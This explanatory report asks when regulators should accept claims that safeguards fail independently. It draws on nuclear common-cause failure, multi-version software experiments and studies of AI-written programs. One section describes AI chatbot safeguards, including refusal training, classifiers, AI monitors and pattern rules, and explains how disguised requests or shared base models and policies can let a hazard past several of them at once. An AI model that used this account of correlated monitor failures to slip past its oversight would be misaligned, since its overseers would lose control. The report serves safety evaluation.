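# When regulators should accept AI developers' claims that safeguards are independent

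## What does it mean for two safeguards to be independent?

Two safeguards are independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from causing harm, such as the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor or a filter on an AI chatbot's answers. Engineers install several because any single one will sometimes fail. The extra safeguards add less protection if they tend to fail on the same occasions.

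AI developers often defend releasing a model by pointing to several safeguards. For example, the model refuses most requests for help with a biological weapon, a filter catches most of the answers that get through, and the developer concludes that almost nothing passes both. Nuclear regulators have weighed arguments of this kind for more than half a century. The concern that one cause might disable several protections together goes back to early 1969, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), which American reviewers use for computer-based reactor controls. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, asked manufacturers to search their plant designs for this problem. The problem became more pressing when plants began replacing analogue protection equipment with computers.

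### Redundant channels and identical software

A digital protection system is computer-based equipment that detects dangerous conditions in a reactor, shuts it down and starts emergency cooling. Sensors measure quantities such as temperature and pressure, and a processor compares each reading with a preset limit. A reading beyond the limit produces a trip signal, which makes the control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Other parts of the system start the pumps and open the valves that keep the core cool afterwards.

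Plants run several copies of this chain, often four, each with its own sensors and processors. Engineers call the copies channels or divisions. Voting logic combines their signals, commonly so that any two of the four can shut down the reactor. A single failed sensor then can't block a needed shutdown or cause a needless one, and technicians can take a channel out of service for repair while the plant runs. This is redundancy, which means having more than one safeguard or channel that can do the same job.

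Redundancy protects well against random faults. Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, argue that it also gave some protection against weaknesses that every channel shared, because differences in manufacture, surroundings and use spread hardware failures over time. Staff could often find and fix the first failure before the next one occurred. But at the Salem plant in New Jersey, the pivots in all the breakers that release the control rods lacked the lubrication they needed, and none of the breakers would open on low voltage.

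Software faults tend to make redundant channels fail at the same time. Every channel that runs the same program contains the same programming mistakes, and the channels receive nearly the same readings at nearly the same moment, so they execute the faulty lines together. Wyman and Johnson describe a case at the Turkey Point plant in Florida, where redundant controllers managed the switching of equipment onto emergency power. The controllers ran periodic self-tests, which they should have stopped when a real demand arrived. A bug prevented this, and when the demand came, every unit was in self-test and stayed there. Staff found the fault during a test, so it had no safety consequences, but the redundant controllers had given no protection against it.

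The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls such a mistake a latent design defect, which stays hidden through design reviews and testing until particular conditions trigger it. The result is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards or channels fail from one cause. The Commission treats redundant channels as vulnerable if they have identical requirements, designs or copies of software, or if they have unidentified dependencies, especially where they share resources such as networks and power supplies. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021), from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that most redundant digital designs use similar platforms or software.

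### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Independence is different from redundancy, diversity and separation, though people often confuse it with them. A system can have any one of the four without the other three.

| Property | Meaning | Having it without the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | More than one safeguard or channel can do the same job | Two identical pumps stand side by side on one power cable. Either could cool the core alone, but a break in the cable stops both. |
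| Diversity | Engineers build the safeguards in different ways, so that they are unlikely to contain the same defect | An electric pump and a steam pump stand in one room, and the core needs the flow of both. Neither can replace the other, and one flood stops both. |
| Physical or electronic separation | Distance, walls or the absence of data links keep a fault in one place from spreading to another | Two controllers in different buildings run the same program and operate different valves. An error in the program's calendar stops both on the same day. |
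| Statistical independence | The failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails | Two relief valves of the same make sit on one rack and protect different tanks. If they fail only from random wear, a stuck valve does not make its neighbour more likely to stick. |

Designers usually combine these properties to try to make safeguards independent, but a small detail can defeat the attempt. Wyman and Johnson describe the Space Shuttle, which four identical computers controlled during launch. A fifth computer, of a different type and with different software, served as a backup, but all five took their timing from one clock. A few minutes before one launch, a problem with the clock's synchronisation made the four main computers appear to fail, and the launch team called it off.

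Engineering vocabulary adds to the confusion. Nuclear engineers use "communication independence" to mean that channels cannot disturb one another by exchanging data, which is a form of electronic separation. An applicant, the company asking a regulator for approval, can truthfully call two channels independent in that sense even if both contain the same bug. Multiplying the channels' failure rates to calculate how often both will fail together is valid only if their failures are statistically independent.

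### The multiplication argument and the beta factor

Suppose that a filter misses 1% of dangerous cases and that a monitor, working on the same cases, also misses 1%. The joint miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that neither of them stops:

joint miss rate = (filter's miss rate) × (monitor's miss rate *among the cases the filter missed*)

If the filter and the monitor each miss 1% of dangerous cases and are independent, the monitor does no worse on the cases the filter misses than on any others. Together they miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of dangerous cases, or one in 10,000. A third independent safeguard of the same quality would reduce this to one in a million, which is why the argument appeals to anyone who has to defend a system made of imperfect parts.

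Reliability engineers have a simple way to describe what a shared cause does to this sum. The beta factor, written β, is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a common cause, one that defeats the other safeguards as well. If each safeguard has a miss rate Q, then βQ of it comes from the common cause and (1 − β)Q from faults of its own. Both safeguards miss a case when the common cause is at work, or when their separate faults happen to coincide:

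joint miss rate ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 0.108%. When one failure in ten has a shared cause, the joint miss rate is therefore roughly eleven times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two individual rates. Even a β of 0.01 nearly doubles that 0.01%, to about 0.02%.

Almost all of the 0.108% joint miss rate comes from the common-cause term, which more safeguards of the same kind do not reduce. Adding another safeguard that the same cause also defeats lowers the joint miss rate only to just over 0.100%, whereas it would be 0.0001% if all the safeguards were independent. The developer would reduce the miss rate far more by finding and removing the shared cause than by adding another safeguard.

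Beta is hard to estimate. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, estimated it for a reactor trip system with four divisions, eight identical processors and no diversity in the software. They had too little failure data to calculate a value directly, so they graded the system's defences under eight headings, including separation, testing and safety culture, and used a weighted table to convert the grades into a number. For a failure of all eight processors together, beta was 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. More than half of the software figure came from the bottom grade for redundancy and diversity. With a beta of 0.429, the joint miss rate in the example of the filter and the monitor rises to about 0.43%, some 43 times the rate if the two were independent.

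Beta is only a share of the failures, so a system with a high beta is not necessarily dangerous. In the same model, a mechanical failure common to the control rods accounted for over 95% of the chance that the whole trip system would fail, and software hardly affected that chance. But the 0.429 figure is a structured opinion about a design, and nobody has counted failures to check it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these software failures are.

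When any one safeguard can block an action, adding more stops more harmful actions but also more legitimate ones. Two independent safeguards that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 2%. Nuclear engineers call unneeded activation of a safeguard "spurious operation" and treat it as a hazard because it can disrupt the plant. So regulators cannot resolve every doubt about independence by requiring another safeguard.

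### The safeguards around an AI model

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists harmlessness training, refusal techniques, and the monitoring of inputs and outputs as general safeguards in developers' safety frameworks. In practice, a large language model may have six kinds of safeguards.

- Trained refusal is part of the model itself. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and the tendency sits in the same network that holds its other abilities. A user who finds a wording unlike anything in that training may get an answer.
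- Input and output classifiers are separate models that score a user's request, or the main model's reply, for signs of danger. A high score can block the exchange or alter it. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company describes a system that switches some biology questions to a less capable model, and an update that cut such switches by about 85% because too many of the questions were harmless.
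- An AI monitor is a language model with instructions to examine another model's work and flag suspicious steps. Where a model can act through software tools, a monitor may give a verdict on each proposed action before it runs.
- Fixed rules involve no learned judgement. The set that Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested consists of 174 text patterns, and software compares every proposed action with them. An action phrased in a way that matches no pattern goes through.
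- Account controls apply to the user and include usage limits, warnings and suspension. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers the monitoring of users alongside classifiers.
- In human review, people read flagged conversations or approve risky actions. They can bring knowledge that no automated check has, but they are slow and mostly see what another safeguard refers to them. A verdict of "send to a reviewer" stops nothing if no reviewer is on duty.

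These safeguards look more varied than four copies of one reactor program, but some of the variety may be superficial because they can have a great deal in common.

Two safeguards may share a base model, a general-purpose network that developers adapt into more specialised ones. If a chatbot and its monitor are built on the same base model, a disguised request that gets past the chatbot may get past the monitor too. Safeguards built on different base models can still share training data, so a type of attack missing from that data would be new to all of them.

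A shared written policy is easier to overlook. The same document may guide the refusal training, the labelling of classifier examples and the handbook for human reviewers. If the policy omits a hazard, all three safeguards will let that hazard through even though they work as intended. Nuclear engineers recognize this problem in software, where Wyman and Johnson judged that errors in a program's requirements cause much more trouble than errors in its code.

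Several safeguards may also come from one vendor, which can change them all in a single update, and the operator may not notice. When Yang requested a particular AI model from a vendor, the vendor's service supplied a different version in 50 of 112 batches. Shared infrastructure is the most familiar of these problems, since an overloaded server or a wrong setting can switch off a classifier and a monitor together.

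Some safeguards depend directly on others. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company's classifiers help it decide when to steer a response and when to act against an account. If account enforcement relies only on those classifiers for warnings, a request they miss won't trigger enforcement either, so the two act as a single safeguard for that request even if they are listed separately.

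AI policy took much of its thinking about layers from nuclear safety. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) recommends defence-in-depth for AI and borrows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, which calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". The paper also describes a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and a single switch prevented the explosion. Multiplying the four failure rates in advance would have left out the crash, the most likely reason for several mechanisms to fail together.

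*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems within the law, applies the same product rule to AI safeguards that fail independently, and warns that correlated failure reduces the benefit. It recommends spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. Yang describes the rule as the usual justification for stacking checks on an AI's actions, and found that it held for some pairs of safeguards but not for others.

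If a developer tests a classifier and a monitor separately and finds that each misses 1% of dangerous cases, this doesn't show that only one case in 10,000 would get past both. That depends on how often the monitor misses cases the classifier has already missed. Out of 10,000 dangerous test cases, the classifier would miss about 100. The monitor would miss one of those if the two safeguards were independent, and about eleven with a beta of 0.1. The separate test results would be the same either way, so the regulator has to decide what evidence would justify multiplying the two miss rates.

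## How often do separately written programs fail together?

If redundant channels fail together because they run the same program, an obvious remedy is to write a different program for each. In N-version programming, which computer scientists proposed in the late 1970s, several teams each write a complete program from the same specification without consulting each other. The N programs, or versions, run in parallel on the same inputs, and a component called a voter outputs the majority answer.

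Multi-version programming was attractive because the multiplication argument implied that a majority of the versions would very rarely fail on the same input. Some supporters concluded that developers could test each version less thoroughly. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) even mentions a suggestion that hobbyists could supply the versions by mail order. By then pairs of separately written programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, but nobody had run an experiment designed to check whether such programs fail independently.

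### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar reflections and determines whether to launch a missile interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and an earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities in the specification. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. They sent their questions by email, and if a question revealed a flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone.

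Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 randomly generated cases. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out the faults that several programs shared. All 27 programs passed. The experimenters then ran them on a million further cases and compared their output with that of a reference program that had already run several million tests. Each case required 241 yes-or-no results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure. Each case represented an unusual event on the radar, so a million cases corresponded to about twenty years of use.

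The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of cases, and the average was about 700 failures per million cases. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 127 cases. In the experiment, this happened on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as expected and about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

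Distance between the teams made no difference. One Virginia version failed on 323 cases, and a version from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

The experimenters traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults found in only one program were often ordinary slips, such as using the wrong variable to look up a value in a list. The shared faults were more obscure. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

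By contrast, another shared mistake rarely made programs fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on the same case only eight times. The number of mistakes that two programs share is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will fail together.

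Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone, and they did not blame the specification for the shared failures. They also suggested that compilers and tests might catch most of the slips that only one person makes, leaving the misconceptions that many people share.

### The dispute over the result

Defenders of N-version programming objected strongly. Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped invent the method, and from three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

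The critics mainly complained that the students had followed no disciplined development process. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs passed acceptance. The critics also called the testing inadequate and the problem too small, because its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA study. The teams in that study removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair, and the critics presented this as a contrary result.

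Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted the wrong thing. Independence concerns failures on the same input, and two different faults can cause such failures as easily as two identical ones. In their own experiment, some joint failures came from faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs. They also pointed out that UCLA's longer specification laid down algorithms and intermediate results, which left its teams less room to differ. On program quality, they noted that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, though they granted that one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

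One valid criticism is that the programmers were students and the programs were short, so the experiment cannot show how often large industrial programs fail together. But the critics' own experiments had the same weakness, and none had tested for independence. The best evidence on the disagreement came from a NASA-led project in which four universities produced 20 programs, using a development method close to UCLA's. The team that analysed the failures included one of the critics, John Kelly, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

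Knight and Leveson confined their conclusion to the program they had studied and denied their critics' claim that they had said N-version programming doesn't work. It worked quite well on their programs. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for three versions with a majority vote, so voting removed about 94% of the failures. If the versions had failed independently, the rate with voting would have been about 0.000001. Someone who multiplied the single-version failure rates would therefore have correctly expected an improvement but overestimated it by a factor of roughly forty.

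### Why isolation does not produce independence

Programs can fail together even when the people who wrote them never communicated. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how this can happen, using a model in which the teams have no influence on each other.

They start from the idea that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Of all the programs that teams might write to a given specification, θ(x) is the share that fail on input x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of the input. If we pick a program at random, and an input at random from those that arise in use, the chance of a failure is the average difficulty, E[θ].

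Now pick two programs independently and give both of them the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x). Nothing connects the two teams, so the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². The chance that both fail on an input we have not yet chosen is the average of this over all inputs, E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity, which measures how widely it spreads around its average, equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives the result:

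P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The multiplication argument gives only the squared average, so its error is the variance. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

Assuming independence can greatly understate how often two versions fail together. Suppose that each version fails with probability 0.1 on the same 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.001 × 0.001 of inputs, or one in a million. The model gives 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, a hundred times as many. The rate is higher because the first version fails only on hard inputs, and on those the second version fails one time in ten instead of one in a thousand. An engineer using the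 beta factor would need a value of about 0.1 for this pair, even though nothing links the two programs except the problem they solve.

Adding a third version helps less than it would if failures were independent. All three fail together on 0.01 × 0.1³ of inputs, or one in 100,000, rather than one in a billion.

Even highly reliable programs can fail together more often than independence would predict, if their failures are concentrated on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee gave a hypothetical but plausible example in which almost 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, the hardest inputs cause 10% of programs to fail, and the average failure rate is two in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen. If some inputs would cause more than half of all the programs that teams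 might write to fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely.

The model also bears on the dispute about Knight and Leveson's methods. It already assumes perfect isolation between the teams, so stricter rules about who may talk to whom cannot make the failures independent. A better development process could still reduce joint failures by making the hard inputs easier to handle correctly.

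However, the formula describes an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might write, and any particular pair may do better or worse. It also does not help an engineer calculate a figure for a new system. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that measuring the difficulty of a single input would require many separately written programs, and a real project has two or three.

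### Whether different methods can do better

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must work in different ways. A project might, for instance, require one team to use a different programming language or a different testing method from the other. Inputs that are hard for programs written by method A may then be easy for programs written by method B, so each method has its own difficulty, θA and θB. The steps are the same as before, but covariance takes the place of variance:

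P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative, so two deliberately different methods can in principle lead to fewer joint failures than independence would.

Suppose each method has its own hard 1% of inputs, on which its programs fail with probability 0.1, and its programs never fail on other inputs. If failures were independent, we would again expect one joint failure per million inputs.

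| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| One in 10 | 10 |
| One in 100 | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Even when nine-tenths of the hard inputs differ between methods, joint failures are ten times as common as independence predicts. The joint failure rate matches that prediction only if the methods' hard inputs overlap no more than they would by chance.

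A project manager can require different programming languages but cannot choose how strongly the programs' failures covary, which depends on where the difficulty comes from. Some difficulty comes from the language. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website, which found that using different languages made the programs more diverse. For example, programmers using C were more likely to get a certain kind of loop wrong than those using Pascal. The study also found that the benefit of combining versions shrank as the individual versions became more reliable. Other difficulty comes from the problem itself, and changing the language does not remove it. A programmer can forget in any language that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

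Testing can also change how much the versions differ. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make them less diverse. If both versions go through the same tests, any faults left in either are ones those tests do not reveal. This is why Knight and Leveson gave each program its own acceptance test.

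### Programs written by AI

Cost used to be the main practical obstacle to N-version programming, because each version needed its own team. AI coding agents, which write and correct programs with little supervision, can now produce dozens of versions cheaply. Two studies from 2026 tested whether versions written by agents fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification. They requested 69 programs using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, then ran the 48 that passed a 200-case acceptance test on a million cases. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. The predictions for voting triples and for the students' coincident failures follow from the published failure rates.

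| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27, by students | 48, by AI agents |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of a single version, per million cases | 702 | 387.44 |
| Cases on which two or more versions failed, if independent | about 127 | 115.36 |
| Cases on which two or more versions failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of three versions with a majority vote, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
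| Average failures of three versions with a majority vote, observed | about 40 | 130.99 |

The AI agents' programs were better individually, and 56% of them never failed. Voting cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, and 68% of all possible triples had no failures. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

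But voting helped the AI agents' programs much less than it had helped the students'. Single AI-written programs failed only about half as often as single student programs, yet triples of AI-written programs failed about three times as often as triples of student programs. Much of the AI programs' gain from voting came from triples in which two better programs could outvote one very bad one, which failed 10,469 times on its own. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, not far above the triples' average of 131.

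Many of the programs failed together because they had the same fault. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same cases. In most of these 121 pairs the programs came from different agent systems, and in many they were written in different languages. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, for instance when the points lie almost in a line. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, and they found one real ambiguity, about angles. But the circle fault looks more like a mistake in geometry, of the kind the students had made forty years earlier.

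A single problem may not be representative. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem. They then simulated majority votes among three or five programs and compared the improvement with what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

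For example, if independent failures would have raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.95, and voting raised it to 0.91, then voting achieved 0.03 of a possible 0.07, or 43% of the gain. Actual average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These increases were 43% of the gain expected from independent failures for three programs and 44% for five. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell to 27% for three programs and 24% for five.

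Changing the model made the most difference, changing the language a little, and changing the prompt almost none. The least correlated pair of models achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. One pair of weak models did worse with five programs than the two models did alone, on average. No combination beat the best single model, which had a reliability of 0.98. A developer with one very good version can therefore reduce reliability by adding weaker versions to the vote.

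Failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which the hardest inputs produce most of the joint failures. It is also a problem for safety, because safeguards often exist to handle rare and extreme conditions.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to see why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged within it. A reviewer who looked only at which tests each program failed would have overestimated how much these programs differed.

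The study left out the largest models, partly because of their cost, and it used short contest problems, which are unlike most safety software. The study argues that such problems should favour independence because they are self-contained and precisely specified. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, so newer models may share fewer still. But programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same inputs, so better models alone would not justify multiplying failure rates.

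### What a regulator can credit

Littlewood and colleagues found that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several separately written versions of a program were more reliable on average than single versions, and sometimes much more reliable. Some evidence also comes from a 1985 trial by Anderson and others, recounted by Ashmore and colleagues, on a naval command and control system that professional programmers wrote to normal commercial standards. The system checked the output of one version and switched to an alternative if the output looked wrong, which dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures.

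A regulator, however, has to judge one particular system, and can learn little about it from the average. In the 1986 experiment, some voting triples were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that combining two versions that each fail once in a thousand demands does not produce a system that fails once in a million, and that someone has to measure the combined system's reliability.

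Testing a system's reliability directly becomes impractical as the claimed failure rate falls. To be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in a thousand demands, a tester must see it handle about 4,600 demands without a failure. A claim of one failure in a million would take about 4.6 million. Assuming independence is tempting because two manageable tests, each showing that a program fails no more than once in a thousand demands, would then appear to support a claim that both fail together no more than once in a million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at very high levels of reliability, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

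Aviation has mostly treated software diversity as a benefit of unknown size. The industry's main software standard, DO-178C, notes that how much two programs differ usually cannot be measured, so developers generally use diversity as extra protection on top of the standard's other requirements. Airbus put diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, but the aircraft's certification did not rely on it, according to Littlewood and colleagues. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements.

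A regulator can likewise accept a second version as an improvement without accepting any figure for how much it improves safety. If an applicant wants credit for a specific figure, the evidence has to include tests of both versions on the same inputs, including the hard ones, and a count of how often they fail together.

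## What must a nuclear applicant show before independence is credited?

American nuclear regulators presume that redundant digital channels can fail together, and an applicant who claims otherwise has to supply the evidence. This presumption predates the digital equipment. The Atomic Energy Commission raised the problem with reactor manufacturers in 1969, and two years later it issued the General Design Criteria, the basic design rules for American reactors. According to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the rules named "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" as a matter that still lacked specific requirements, but applicants still had to consider such failures.

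A method for considering common-cause failures came from the NRC staff's 1979 review of the protection system of RESAR-414, which the NRC describes as a standardised Westinghouse plant design. According to Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, the staff asked whether the control system, the reactor trip and the emergency cooling were separate and different enough for the plant to survive such a failure, because there would have been too many possible failures to analyse one by one. Between 1991 and 1993, analysts applied the same principles to four more reactor designs.

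In July 1993 the commissioners who head the NRC turned this practice into policy. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* records that they classed these failures as "beyond design-basis" events, the NRC's term for accidents that are possible but too unlikely for designers to consider fully. They still required every applicant to analyse each such failure in combination with each event in the plant's accident analysis, and to provide a diverse means wherever a failure could disable a safety function. A diverse means is a separate automatic or manual way of performing the lost function that is unlikely to suffer the same common-cause failure.

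The rulings are consistent because engineers cannot use traditional design analysis to predict how likely a software failure is, but they can still calculate its consequences. Classifying the failure as beyond the design basis makes that calculation less demanding. The applicant may use best-estimate methods, which assume realistic conditions such as the plant's normal power level and temperature, instead of the deliberately pessimistic assumptions of ordinary accident analysis. The diverse means may also be lower-grade equipment than the protection system. But under the 1993 policy, an applicant could not skip the analysis by arguing that the failure was improbable.

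### The four points of the policy

The commissioners broadened the policy in 2023, and reviewers now apply it through Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19, dated May 2024. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* has four points.

1. The applicant must assess the defence-in-depth and diversity of the whole plant with the new digital system in it, and demonstrate that it has identified and addressed the vulnerabilities to common-cause failure. The more the system matters to the plant's risk, the more thorough the assessment must be.
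2. The applicant must analyse each postulated failure, meaning each one that it assumes for the sake of the analysis. It may use best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach based on estimated accident frequencies, or both.
3. The applicant must demonstrate that the plant can reasonably prevent or mitigate each failure, or that the failure is not significant to risk. If a failure is significant and the applicant cannot show that its other measures are adequate, it must provide a diverse means.
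4. The main control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and diverse from it, so that operators can start the most important safety functions themselves and monitor them. The applicant may propose a different arrangement if the plant would be as safe.

The safety functions in point 4 vary by reactor. At the light-water reactors now in operation, they include controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the system, and sealing the containment building and keeping it intact.

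Under point 3, an applicant that cannot demonstrate that its measures against a significant failure are adequate has to provide another way of protecting the plant. Reviewers do not have to prove that the channels will fail together or identify a bug. If the evidence is inconclusive, the applicant therefore has to pay for more equipment, which gives it a reason to produce better evidence or a simpler design.

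The diverse means can perform a different function from the one that was lost. If a fault stops the control rods from dropping, for instance, a system that injects boron, which absorbs neutrons, might shut the reactor down instead. The applicant would have to show that the injection works well enough under the accident conditions.

The criteria in the Branch Technical Position are guidance for NRC staff. Applicants can depart from them, but must identify each difference and explain how their alternative satisfies the regulations. The criteria also give applicants some certainty, because they state conditions under which the reviewer "should conclude" that a claim is acceptable.

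### Which systems need a detailed assessment

An applicant can check its own records for identical designs and software, which are among the features that make redundant channels suspect. Unidentified dependencies are harder to rule out, because a list of known connections cannot show that there are no others. The NRC reasons that digital systems, unless they are relatively simple, have too many possible failure mechanisms for anyone to know or test them all.

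Digital upgrades can create new dependencies. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2015), a draft of an earlier revision, notes that many older plants used separate analogue components for the reactor trip and for starting emergency cooling, while a digital design may combine both functions in one system. A random fault could then affect both in one channel, and a common-cause failure could affect both in every channel.

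The amount of analysis depends on the system's safety significance. The NRC considers both whether the equipment is "safety-related", a regulatory class for equipment that the plant formally relies on in an accident, and whether its function is "safety-significant", which means that losing it could seriously weaken the plant's defences, reduce its safety margins or increase its risk.

A system that meets both descriptions has high safety significance and always needs a detailed assessment. The reactor trip system is an example, since some dangerous conditions require an immediate response. A system that meets only one has lower significance, and its assessment can be less rigorous. For example, the chiller that cools the control room is safety-related, but if it fails, staff have procedures and other equipment for controlling the temperature, and they can shut the plant down if necessary.

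Systems that meet neither description have the lowest significance, and the applicant need not assess them in detail. It must still analyse what would happen if such a system failed or acted when it should not, and show that neither event would harm a safety function or put the plant in a condition that staff could not reasonably handle. The system must also have no connection to a more significant one.

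Reviewers assess connected systems by the methods appropriate to the most significant of them. This rule keeps an applicant from dividing a plant into pieces that each look harmless. If a trip signal must pass through the ordinary control system to reach the equipment it operates, everything on that path belongs in the highest category.

### Ruling out a failure

An applicant can try to show that a particular common-cause failure needs no further consideration. There are four ways to do this, and the applicant may combine them or use different ones for different parts of a system.

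**Diversity inside the system.** The applicant can build the system in portions that are unlikely to contain the same defect. The NRC then expects evidence on five matters:

- Each portion can perform every safety function on its own, and the portions differ enough to deal with spurious operation as well.
- The portions do not rely on common components, and their hardware and software are not vulnerable to the same common-cause failures.
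- They share no power supply, memory, data link or other resource whose failure could defeat the safety function, and no engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect all of them.
- Each portion is reliable and available in the conditions in which the plant would need it.
- Staff test each portion periodically to confirm that it still works.

The first condition excludes arrangements in which the portions differ but the plant needs them all, such as an electric pump and a steam pump that must both run to cool the core. The condition about tools is easier to overlook. Suppose two teams write different programs for two different processors, but technicians use one laptop to load the trip limits into both. A fault in the laptop's software could put the same wrong limit in both processors, even if neither team made a mistake.

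The condition about resources reflects a principle that Preckshot stated in 1994. Diverse equipment counts as failing together unless it is also independent, meaning physically and electronically separated, because a fault in one part could otherwise spread to the other. An applicant therefore cannot substitute diversity for separation.

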